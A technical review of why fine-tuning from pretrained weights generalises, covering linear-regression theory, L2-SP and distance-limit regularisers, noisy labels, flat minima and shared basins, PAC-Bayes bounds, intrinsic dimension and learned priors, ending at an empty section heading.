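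(1 − n/d)·|w* − w₀|² + σ²n/(d − n − 1)

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, which studies models that learn a sequence of tasks, starting each task from the weights learned on the previous one. (One line of their proof misprints the final − 1 as + 1.) Only the term with |w* − w₀|² depends on the starting point.

Take d = 1,000 weights, with |w*|² = 1 and |w* − w₀|² = 0.2. The expected excess errors are:

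| Target examples | Noise variance σ² | Start at zero | Start at w₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 900 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.93 |

Without noise, the pretrained start cuts the error to a fifth at both 200 and 900 examples, but the absolute reduction shrinks from 0.64 to 0.08. From 1,000 examples on, only one set of weights fits the data, so the starting point no longer matters.

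With noise, fine-tuning still has a lower error than training from scratch, by 0.64 at 200 examples and 0.08 at 900, but at 900 examples the noise adds 0.91 to both errors. The pretrained weights had an excess error of 0.2 before fine-tuning, so an exact fit to 200 noisy examples barely improves them, and an exact fit to 900 makes them much worse. In this example, exact fitting improves on the untouched pretrained weights only with fewer than 499 examples or with many more examples than weights.

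Noise increases the error most when n is close to d. The training inputs then nearly determine all the weights but cover some directions only weakly, so small errors in the answers cause large changes in the weights. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) describes how the error peaks when the numbers of weights and examples are close, then falls as weights are added. When there are at least two more examples than weights, the expected excess error is σ²d/(n − d − 1) whatever the starting point, which is 0.10 at 2,000 examples.

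A starting point can also increase the error. If |w* − w₀|² were 1.5, the noiseless error at 200 examples would be 1.20, compared with 0.80 from zero. Expanding the square shows that starting from w₀ gives a lower error than starting from zero only if w₀·w* is greater than |w₀|²/2. Pretrained weights that point in exactly the right direction therefore increase the error if they are more than twice as long as w*. *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* (2021) finds that the gain from transfer on a new input depends on which directions that input lies along, so transfer can help on average and still increase the error on some inputs.

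### Why distance alone is the wrong measure

The formula above depends only on the distance between w₀ and w* because isotropic inputs vary equally in all directions. Real inputs do not. In MNIST, for example, the pixels near the centre vary a lot from digit to digit and those in the corners hardly at all. For noiseless labels, Shachaf and colleagues give the error as

|Σ^½ P⊥(w* − w₀)|²

where P⊥ keeps only the part perpendicular to the training inputs. Σ is the covariance matrix of the target inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. An error left in a high-variance direction raises the test error more than an equal one in a low-variance direction. But a few examples are enough to correct errors in high-variance directions, whereas low-variance ones take many more.

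Their upper bound on the error shows this trade-off. It splits w* − w₀ into a part along the directions in which the inputs vary most and a part along the rest. The first part's contribution to the bound shrinks as n^−1.5, and the second's shrinks more slowly, as n^−0.5.

They checked this with 1,000 weights, giving the inputs a variance of 1.5 in 50 directions and 0.3 in the other 950. They compared two starts at the same distance from the true weights, one wrong only in the 50 high-variance directions and one wrong only in the other 950. Before fine-tuning, the first start had five times the error of the second, because 1.5 is five times 0.3. Its error was still higher after fine-tuning on very few examples. As examples were added, its error dropped sharply, fell below the other's, and reached zero well before there were as many examples as weights.

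Shachaf and colleagues also tested how well distance predicts performance on real images. They trained linear models to tell two MNIST digits apart, such as 2 and 3, then fine-tuned them on another pair, such as 5 and 6. With 15 target examples, R² (the share of variation in performance across task pairs that a predictor accounts for) was 0.68 for distance alone, 0.75 for an earlier bound adapted to fine-tuning, and 0.89 for their own bound, which also uses the covariance. With 30 examples, the figures were 0.62, 0.67 and 0.69. Distance therefore predicted performance only partly, and including the covariance helped more with 15 examples than with 30.

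#### What depth changes

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. The result is still a linear function of the input, but gradient descent reaches a different solution. The updates to the first matrix lie in the span of the training inputs, so its part perpendicular to them stays fixed, as in ordinary regression. But the later matrices multiply that fixed part, and as they grow or shrink they rescale it. In the limit of infinite depth, Shachaf and colleagues find that the trained network computes

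P∥w* + (|P∥w*| / |P∥w₀|)·P⊥w₀

where P∥ projects onto the span of the training inputs. Training thus rescales the part of w₀ that the data cannot correct, by the ratio it learned from the part the data can correct.

An infinitely deep network is not harmed by starting weights w₀ that have the same direction as the true weights w* but the wrong length. If w₀ = 3w*, ordinary regression from w₀ has four times the error of regression from zero, because w₀ is twice as far from w* as zero is and the error grows with the square of that distance. The infinitely deep network has zero error, even after a single example. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, its error depends on the angle between w₀ and w* and on the length of w*, but not on the length of w₀. In experiments, the effect appeared at modest depths. With 100 examples and 1,000 weights, deeper networks did better as the difference in length between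 w₀ and w* grew.

Depth also makes it risky to freeze layers. If pretraining began from very small weights and the first layer is then frozen, fine-tuning can only multiply the pretrained function by a constant, however many target examples there are. Starting pretraining from larger weights, or pretraining on several tasks, may avoid this.

These theorems assume that pretraining learned its task perfectly, that the labels have no noise, and that the true relation is linear. Shachaf and colleagues also proved a bound for a two-layer nonlinear network. The error is at most about 6|w* − w₀|/√n plus a term for the limited sample. This bound again depends on distance, but the proof is for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. They expect the covariance to matter in the nonlinear case too.

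### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

Gradient descent prefers nearby solutions only among those that fit the data exactly. If some labels are wrong, it fits them anyway, and the noise term in the formula is the cost. A penalty on distance lets the model stop short of an exact fit. In linear regression this means minimising

Σᵢ(xᵢ·w − yᵢ)² + μ|w − w₀|²

As μ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches ŵ, the one that gradient descent finds from w₀. Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, work out the best strength and the error it gives. In the notation used here, the best μ is σ²d/|w* − w₀|², so the penalty should be strong when the labels are noisy and the start is good. Applying their formula for large d to the example above, with σ² = 0.1, gives these excess errors:

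| Method | 200 examples | 900 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit, from zero | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Exact fit, from w₀ | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Best penalty towards zero | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Best penalty towards w₀ | 0.17 | 0.11 |

With 200 examples, the penalty adds almost no benefit beyond that of a good starting point. With 900 examples, it removes most of the error caused by noise, and pulling the weights towards w₀ leaves about a third as much error as pulling them towards zero.

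This is a best case, because in practice nobody knows |w* − w₀| and the source weights are themselves estimates. Dar and colleagues show that pulling the target model towards the source weights works better than pulling it towards zero if the difference between the tasks plus the error in the source weights is less than the size of the true target weights. If the source task had about as many examples as weights, its solution has the same peak in error, and the pull passes that error on to the target model.

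#### L2-SP

Fine-tuning a deep network usually includes ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so away from what pretraining learned. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, replace it with a penalty they call L2-SP, for "starting point":

(α/2)|w_S − w_S⁰|² + (β/2)|w_N|²

Here w_S are the weights that the network shares with the pretrained one, w_S⁰ are their pretrained values, and w_N are the weights of the new last layer, which has no pretrained values. Near the minimum of the unpenalised loss, in a direction where that loss has curvature λ, the solution is approximately a weighted average, with weight λ/(λ + α) on the value that minimises the unpenalised loss and α/(λ + α) on the pretrained value. The penalty therefore keeps the weights close to their pretrained values in directions where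 the loss is nearly flat, and has little effect where the target data constrain them strongly.

In a comparison with five runs per method, fine-tuning ResNet-101, a 101-layer image network, with L2-SP instead of weight decay raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes (MIT Indoors) and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. On Caltech 256, a collection of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.4% with 60 training images per class and from 81.5% to 83.5% with 30. The larger gain with fewer images is what one would expect of a regulariser.

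Networks fine-tuned with L2-SP also kept more of their accuracy on the source task. After fine-tuning the networks on indoor scenes, the team put the original classification layer back and found that source-task accuracy had fallen by 24.1 points with weight decay and 5.3 points with L2-SP. Freezing the early layers considerably improved fine-tuning with weight decay, but the result never beat L2-SP with every layer free to change.

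In linear regression, a loss with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights has a single minimum, so training reaches it from any starting point. In deep networks, the penalty does not replace the pretrained start. Grachten and Chacón applied it to networks that started from random weights, and concluded that they behaved much like networks trained from scratch.

#### Limits instead of penalties

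Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, set a hard limit on how far each layer may move. After every update, the algorithm checks the distance between a layer's new weights Ŵ and its pretrained weights W⁰. If it exceeds the limit γ, the algorithm pulls the weights straight back to the boundary:

W = W⁰ + (Ŵ − W⁰) / max(1, |Ŵ − W⁰|/γ)

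For linear models, limiting how far the weights can move from their pretrained values is equivalent to penalising that distance. Gouk and colleagues argue that the two differ for deep networks. With the limit, many layers ended up exactly at the maximum distance, whereas a penalty did not hold them at any particular distance. They tried Euclidean distance and one based on the largest total change in the weights feeding any single unit. They preferred the second because it makes their bound on test loss tighter, though the bound is still too loose to guarantee anything useful.

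In *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, Li and Zhang limit how far each layer can move from its pretrained weights, with a different limit for each layer. They measured these distances in ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet-18 and found that the early layers stay close to their pretrained values while later layers move much further. A single limit for all layers therefore restrains only the later ones. Their limit for layer i is D·γ^(i−1), where D is the limit for the first layer and γ is greater than 1, so the limits loosen with depth. A PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of guarantee on test loss, motivated the design.

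They combine the limits with self-labelling, which uses the network's own predictions to correct the training labels. If the network confidently predicts a different label from the one given, the algorithm replaces the given label with the prediction. It also weights each example by exp(−loss/τ), where τ is a constant, so that examples with a higher loss count for less.

Both teams fine-tuned a ResNet-101 on seven image collections, though only some of the collections are the same. Averaging their test accuracies over the seven gives, in per cent:

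| Method | Gouk and colleagues | Li and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.4 | 81.9 |
| Label smoothing | 78.1 | 83.1 |
| L2-SP | 77.1 | 84.1 |
| Euclidean limit, same for all layers | 79.8 | 83.6 |
| Largest-change limit, same for all layers | 80.9 | not tested on all seven |
| Layer-wise limits with self-labelling | not tested | 84.9 |

Every method beats plain fine-tuning on average, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. On photographs of aircraft, which both teams used, plain fine-tuning reached 51.8% in the experiments of Gouk and colleagues and 74.0% in those of Li and Zhang. The Euclidean limit added 17.8 points to the weaker baseline and 0.9 to the stronger one. Gouk and colleagues found limits clearly better than penalties, whereas in Li and Zhang's experiments L2-SP was slightly ahead of the uniform limit. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards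 slightly less confident answers and takes no account of the pretrained weights, recovered much of the gain in both sets of experiments. Some of the gain therefore comes from having any decent regulariser, and a pull towards the starting point helps less when the baseline is well tuned. In the texture experiments, penalising distance shrank the gap but lowered test accuracy.

### Fine-tuned networks can still memorise wrong labels

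The linear formula predicts that a good start does nothing about the noise term. Li and Zhang tested something close to this in a deep network by randomly changing a share of the training labels of MIT Indoors and fine-tuning a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. During plain fine-tuning, test accuracy rose for the first few epochs, while the network was mostly learning from the correct labels. It then fell as the network fitted the wrong ones, and training accuracy ended more than 20 points above test accuracy. Plain fine-tuning here means fine-tuning with early stopping, which already limits memorisation. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

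| Wrong labels | Plain fine-tuning | Euclidean limit | Layer-wise limits with self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| 40% | 57.5 | 62.7 | 68.1 |
| 60% | 44.6 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| 80% | 27.1 | 30.2 | 34.1 |

The implicit bias towards nearby solutions was therefore too weak to keep the network from memorising. A network with millions of weights can fit a few thousand wrong labels without moving far from its pretrained weights. An explicit limit on that distance added 3 to 7 points. Li and Zhang also tested six methods designed for noisy labels, none of which limits distance. With 40% or 60% wrong labels, five of them beat the Euclidean limit. One of them, early-learning regularisation, reached 71.4% with 20% wrong labels and 55.2% with 60%.

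Regularisation and self-labelling also helped each other. When the algorithm changed a label, the new one was correct about 60% of the time early in training and less often later. The distance limit raised that share. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, it predicts that label, so its predictions can't be used to correct it.

### Distance penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work treats L2-SP as a standard tool and mostly studies where and how strongly to apply it. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the view that gradient descent from a pretrained model already finds solutions close to that model. It makes this preference for nearby solutions explicit by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained model.

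*MAPS* (2025) covers models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It traces earlier methods from L2-SP, which pulls the weights slightly back toward their pretrained values after every update, to hard distance limits, and then to selective projection decay, which sets whether and how far to pull them back at each step. Its own method sets how close each module of the network stays to its pretrained weights, much as Li and Zhang did for each layer.

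Two applications in biology use the plain L2-SP penalty. *SelfAdapt* (2025) adapts networks that outline cells in microscope images to new kinds of image without labels. L2-SP stabilises training in the absence of labels, and it is used alongside ordinary weight decay. *STORM* (2026) fine-tunes a model that predicts how strongly chemical compounds bind to a protein. For each protein, its developers choose the penalty strength and the number of updates using held-out parts of the fine-tuning data, then restart from the pretrained weights, train on all of that data, and test once. Tuning the strength matters because the best value depends on the noise and on the distance to the true weights, neither of which is known in advance.

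*TLDChoiceNet* (2026), on choosing a pretraining data set, reports that weights move less during fine-tuning if the source data resemble the target data. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which a closer task means a shorter path to a solution that fits.

Some target tasks need features that pretraining did not teach, so keeping every weight close to its starting value is not always the aim. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) analyse a network that has learned all but one of the features its target task needs. They prove that if the output weights train much faster than the hidden ones, the pretrained features stay in place while a nearly blank unit learns the missing one. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension d, regardless of how many features the network already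 has. Training from a random start needs more examples than this. Updating all the layers at the same speed can damage the pretrained features.

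## Flat minima, shared basins and generalisation bounds

In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point, and a formula gives the error there. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers study the loss landscape around their solutions. Each point in this landscape is a setting of the weights, and its height is the training loss. The landscape has one horizontal direction for each weight, and its valleys are called basins.

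Many researchers suspect that networks generalise better when their weights lie in wide, flat basins than in narrow ones. The loss landscape for unseen data is similar to the one for training data but slightly shifted. A small shift hardly changes the loss in a flat basin but can raise it sharply in a narrow one. If pretraining puts the weights in or near a flat basin, this would explain how fine-tuning can match the training loss of a random start and still do better on unseen data.

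### Wider valleys after pretraining

Researchers cannot plot a loss surface with millions of dimensions, so they probe it. They can take two trained networks with weights A and B and compute the loss at the mixtures (1 − λ)A + λB, with λ from 0 to 1. If the loss rises somewhere in between, a barrier separates the two solutions. They can also add random noise to the weights and measure how much the loss rises, or compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its trace adds up the curvature over all directions.

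*Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* describes experiments with BERT-large, which has 345 million weights, on four language tasks. One of them, MRPC, is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fine-tuning ran for 3 to 5 epochs and training from random weights for 8 or 16. To plot a loss surface, the researchers chose two directions from the starting weights, one towards the weights reached by training on the task and one towards the weights reached by training on a different task. They rescaled both to the same length and computed the loss on a 40-by-40 grid extending four times that length each way.

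At a similar training loss, networks trained from scratch did worse on unseen data than fine-tuned ones, and the gap was largest on the smaller data sets. The fine-tuned networks were in visibly wider valleys of the loss surface, a stronger effect than the slight flattening that Erhan and colleagues saw on MNIST. When the researchers continued fine-tuning on MRPC for twenty epochs after the usual five, the error on held-out sentences stayed about the same and the weights changed little.

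The pictures make a purely regularising effect look more certain than it is. In the same study's learning curves, models trained from a random start tended to finish with a higher training loss, even after more epochs, so easier optimisation probably accounts for part of pretraining's advantage. The pictures also cover only two directions in a space of 345 million dimensions, and the unit on each axis depends on how far training moved the weights.

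The width of the valley varied between layers. Resetting the lowest 8 of the 24 layers to their pretrained values barely reduced accuracy, but resetting the top 8 sharply increased the loss.

### Staying near the pretrained weights

Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, linked flatness to the similarity between source and target data. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on five image collections and recorded how far the weights moved. Their distance is the sum of the distances in each layer, divided by the square root of the number of target examples. Errors are in per cent:

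| Target data | Training error | Test error | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Webcam | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 0.00 | 4.57 | 1.22 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 0.04 | 21.04 | 2.38 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.00 | 13.95 | 3.70 |

Every network fitted its training set almost perfectly, so the test errors are approximately the generalisation gaps. Liu and colleagues describe the distance as roughly proportional to the error. The car networks break this pattern, since they moved furthest but had a lower error than the bird networks. Task difficulty also affects the comparison, because telling 200 bird species apart is harder than recognising common objects whatever the starting point.

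Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the target fixed. They fine-tuned a small network on 600 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The network had been pretrained on MNIST, on MNIST turned upside down, or on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, all with the same number of images and classes. Pretraining on MNIST improved generalisation a lot, and upside-down MNIST helped slightly less. Fashion-MNIST barely helped, and weights pretrained on it moved as far during fine-tuning as those of a network trained from scratch.

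Liu and colleagues also computed the twenty largest Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training. These were much smaller for the pretrained networks, which means their minima were flatter. The researchers attribute this to pretraining on a large, good data set, which leaves the weights in a wide, flat region. A similar target task needs only small changes, so the weights stay in that region, but a dissimilar one may move them out of it.

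### Two fine-tuned runs share a basin

If pretraining determines the region where fine-tuning ends, separate runs should end in the same one. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* by interpolating between trained networks. They pretrained on ImageNet and used four target sets: chest X-rays from CheXpert, and photographs, clip art and quick sketches from DomainNet.

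There was generally no barrier between two fine-tuned runs, and some of the mixtures did slightly better than either end. Two runs from random weights had a clear barrier between them, even when both began from the same random weights. The Euclidean distances between the final weights of two runs differ in the same way:

| Target data | Two fine-tuned runs | Two runs from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
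| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Sketches | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

People use the word "basin" loosely. Earlier work found that a curved path of low loss connects almost any two solutions, so a loose definition would put almost all solutions in one basin. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore require a basin to be convex, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. Within the basin, the loss must differ from its mean by no more than ε on average. The loss must also rise by at least 2ε on leaving the basin, either by adding random noise of total length about δ at the edge or by continuing along a line through two of its points. On photographs, each pair of fine-tuned solutions shared a basin with an average test error of 21.1% and an ε of 0.4 percentage points. Pairs trained from scratch shared no basin for any reasonable ε.

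A loss barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they have learned different things, because they can have the same hidden units in a different order. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) analyses this symmetry. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights inherit a common order. Neyshabur and colleagues also compared predictions, and found that two fine-tuned networks disagreed on fewer images than two networks trained from scratch.

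Sharing a basin is not evidence that the basin is a good one. Fine-tuned networks end up close together because they start from the same pretrained weights, and they would end up just as close if those weights were a poor starting point.

#### What is transferred besides features

The usual explanation of transfer is that the network reuses features such as edges, textures and shapes. Neyshabur and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of transfer remains without them. They cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks, using block sizes from the whole 224-by-224 image down to single pixels. In the most extreme version, they also shuffled the red, green and blue values of the pixels independently. This removes all visual features and leaves only the overall distribution of pixel values, which they call low-level statistics.

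On photographs and clip art, the relative accuracy advantage of fine-tuning shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the advantage came from reused features. It did not shrink on sketches, which look least like ImageNet pictures. Smaller blocks affected training speed more uniformly across the datasets, drastically slowing training from random weights but having little effect on fine-tuning. Pretrained weights therefore make optimisation easier even when their features are useless, a benefit distinct from regularisation.

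Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. Final accuracy on sketches stopped improving with checkpoints saved after about epoch 10, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60. They suggest that pretraining enters its final basin at some point, and that fine-tuning from any checkpoint after that gives nearly the same accuracy as fine-tuning from the last one. Liu and colleagues instead found that transfer in their networks improved early in pretraining and then became significantly worse, although accuracy on the source data kept rising.

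### From distance and noise to a bound

The evidence so far suggests that a fine-tuned network's generalisation depends on how far its weights moved from their pretrained values and how much disturbance they tolerate. PAC-Bayes bounds, which underlie Li and Zhang's layer-wise limits, combine both measures in one number. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *LENSLLM* (2025) apply these bounds to fine-tuned language models.

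One fixes a prior P, a probability distribution over the weights, before looking at the target data. In *LENSLLM*, P describes random noise around the pretrained weights. One then trains the network and chooses a posterior Q, a second distribution centred on the fine-tuned weights. Q may depend on the target data in any way.

Next comes the difference between the two clouds. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero if the clouds coincide and grows as they separate. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n target examples,

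test error(Q) − training error(Q) ≤ √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

The bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so it holds for the one that training produces. The KL term is the penalty for choosing Q after seeing the data. The prior P has to be independent of those data, because otherwise one could set P equal to Q afterwards and make the penalty zero.

If both clouds are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence is simple:

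KL = distance² / (2σ²)

The distance here is how far fine-tuning moves the weights from their pretrained values. The training error in the theorem is the average error of networks with noise of scale σ added to their weights. A large σ lowers the KL term, but it is useful only if the noisy networks still fit the training data, which requires a flat basin.

Take σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The bounds on the gap are:

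| Distance moved | KL | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 450 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 45,000 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.5 is vacuous, meaning that it excludes no possible error rate. A hundred times more data makes the bound ten times smaller. A basin flat enough for σ = 0.1 has the same effect, because it brings the KL at distance 3 back down to 450.

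The same theorem applies to a random start, with the prior centred on the random initial weights. Pretraining improves the bound only if the weights move less, relative to the noise they tolerate, than they do from a random start. Neyshabur and colleagues used almost the same ratio to compare parts of a network. They defined the criticality of a layer (or block of layers) as the smallest value of distance²/noise², along the path back to its initial weights, that keeps the training loss low. Criticality rose from the input towards the output, so the later layers have narrower low-loss valleys.

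#### What the bound leaves out

The distances in the table are made up, and real ones give much looser bounds. On clip art, the networks in the basin experiments ended 157 from the pretrained weights, and noise of total length about 98 was enough to push a network at the basin's edge out of it. If the network tolerates that much noise, spread evenly over N weights, then σ² = 98²/N and KL is about 1.3N. With 10 million weights and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 25. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise attributes the failure of many standard bounds to the very large number of parameters.

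The theorem also covers a randomised network, whose weights are drawn from Q, rather than the single network that people use. Shrinking the noise to zero doesn't solve this, because the divergence then becomes infinite, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) points out.

That paper also uses the theorem to explain why fine-tuning a forecasting model on one asset's short history adds little. For a fixed value of the bound, the allowed KL grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the paper argues that with few examples the weights can't move far "without paying an unsustainable generalization penalty". An upper bound can't show this, because a network can move a long way and still generalise well, in which case the bound is loose.

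Like the bound for hand-built networks, this one is tightest when the weights stay at their starting values (0.02 at 10,000 examples), however poor the starting network is. The theorem also does not apply if the pretraining data included the target training examples, because the prior then depends on the sample.

### Counting directions

The number of weights dominates the calculation above because the noise is spread over all of them. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many weights fine-tuning really needs. They froze the pretrained weights θ₀ and trained only a short list of d numbers, v:

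θ = θ₀ + M·v

M is a fixed random projection that spreads the d numbers in v over all the weights. Training starts from v = 0, which corresponds to the pretrained network. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, had an intrinsic dimension of 207 on MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, and 774 on QQP, which has about 363,000 question pairs. The smaller BERT-Base had intrinsic dimensions of 1,608 and 8,030 on the same tasks. Among about a dozen published models, larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

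Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 pretraining updates. The dimension fell steadily, though pretraining never used the target data. Versions of the model with a lower dimension had higher accuracy on held-out data and a smaller generalisation gap relative to their error. This correlation doesn't show that the lower dimension caused the improvement, since longer pretraining improves many things at once.

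A model described by only d numbers can't memorise much, and a standard compression theorem bounds its generalisation gap at order √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of weights. For RoBERTa-Large, √(d/m) is 0.24 on MRPC and 0.05 on QQP, but these figures omit a constant and a factor for the precision of each number. Storing each number in 16 bits multiplies d by about 11. If the constant is 1, the bound then becomes 0.15 on QQP and a nearly vacuous 0.79 on MRPC.

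The generalisation bound applies only to networks trained inside the random subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, and Aghajanyan and colleagues say nobody has shown that it stays in such a small space. They show that a good solution exists close to the pretrained weights in a few hundred random directions, but not that ordinary fine-tuning finds it.

### Bounds for billions of weights

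According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound in 2017 for a randomised three-layer network on MNIST. Later work obtained non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but only for compressed versions, such as Llama 2 with 2 bits per weight.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended this to a model with billions of weights after reinforcement learning. In this training, a program checks each answer the model writes, and the model gets a reward if the answer is right. Their prior, which is not Gaussian, halves a weight update's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so KL is roughly the length of the shortest description of the change from the pretrained model.

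To get a short description, they trained a teacher version of Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary LoRA, which trains small added matrices. They then trained a student to imitate it, with only a handful of adjustable numbers in each added matrix, and rounded every number to one of five levels. Only the final student's description length enters the theorem's bound, so the teacher could be as complex as they liked. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy and was on average 14,796 times more compressible.

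Tests of the method covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries, with between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training examples. The accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 9–51% above the pretrained model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. In the first three domains, the length of the description accounted for 7 to 8 points of the shortfall, which by the formula corresponds to an update of about a kilobyte.

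Ordinary LoRA on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding, so the guarantee covers only the deliberately simplified network. It also holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Zhu and colleagues didn't train from scratch for comparison, but the bound clearly depends on pretraining, because a kilobyte is enough to describe the change from a good pretrained model and far too little to describe 4 billion weights learned from scratch.

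### The pretrained weights as a prior

Bayesian methods use the prior during training, not only to analyse the trained network as PAC-Bayes does. Ordinary weight decay is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the L2-SP penalty moves the centre to the pretrained weights. Both penalise movement away from the centre equally in every direction.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, also learned the shape of the prior. They continued pretraining, recorded the weights along the way, and fitted a Gaussian to them. Its covariance Σ is large in directions where the weights could vary without raising the pretraining loss. The penalty for moving the weights by Δ is ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ instead of distance²/(2σ²), so movement along a flat direction is penalised only lightly. They widened the Gaussian by a factor chosen on held-out target data, because certainty about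 which weights suit the source task doesn't carry over to a different task.

The flat directions partly carried over. Moving the pretrained weights along the five main directions of Σ raised the test loss on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) far less than moving them in random directions. A prior with the learned shape also consistently did better than one with the same centre but without that shape.

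The test errors on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels were, in per cent:

| Method | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0 | 36.8 | 4.4 |
| Ensemble of fine-tuned networks | 57.0 | 32.3 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning with the learned prior | 49.3 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| Bayesian averaging with the learned prior | 43.1 | 21.6 | 4.0 |

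Bayesian averaging averages the predictions of ten networks drawn from the posterior, so the fair comparison is with the ensemble of the same size. The third row shows the effect of the prior alone. Once the prior exists, this method takes as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. Building the prior takes the equivalent of about 30 epochs of pretraining.

With 1,000 examples, the learned prior lowers the error of a network that already starts at the pretrained weights by 10 points, so the starting point alone uses only part of what was learned in pretraining. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues don't tabulate training errors, so the gain can't be divided between a smaller gap from training to test error and a better fit to the training data. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights is still a regulariser by construction.

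### Is flatness the right thing to measure?

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes a basic problem with the link between flatness and generalisation in networks of rectified linear units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of these units by 10 and dividing all the weights coming out by 10 changes the curvature of the loss, even though the network still computes exactly the same function.

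Rescaling a network's weights can change the sharpness of a minimum without changing the function the network computes. For example, a network with two weights might have output w₂·max(0, w₁x) and a single training example, x = 1, whose right answer is 1. For positive weights, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and the largest curvature at a minimum is 2(w₁² + w₂²). This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks give identical answers to every input. Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make any such minimum with a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily sharp. If one measures flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, all minima are infinitely flat.

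The PAC-Bayes argument partly avoids the objection because it uses distance as well as flatness. Rescaling from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) also moves the weights about 9 units. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that rescalings that lower sharpness often raise the norm of the weights.

Another answer is adaptive sharpness, which makes the noise on each weight proportional to that weight's size. In the two-weight example, the adaptive curvature is 4 at both points. But transformers have further symmetries, and *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that a meaningful measure of their sharpness has to remove those too.

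#### Poor predictions in practice

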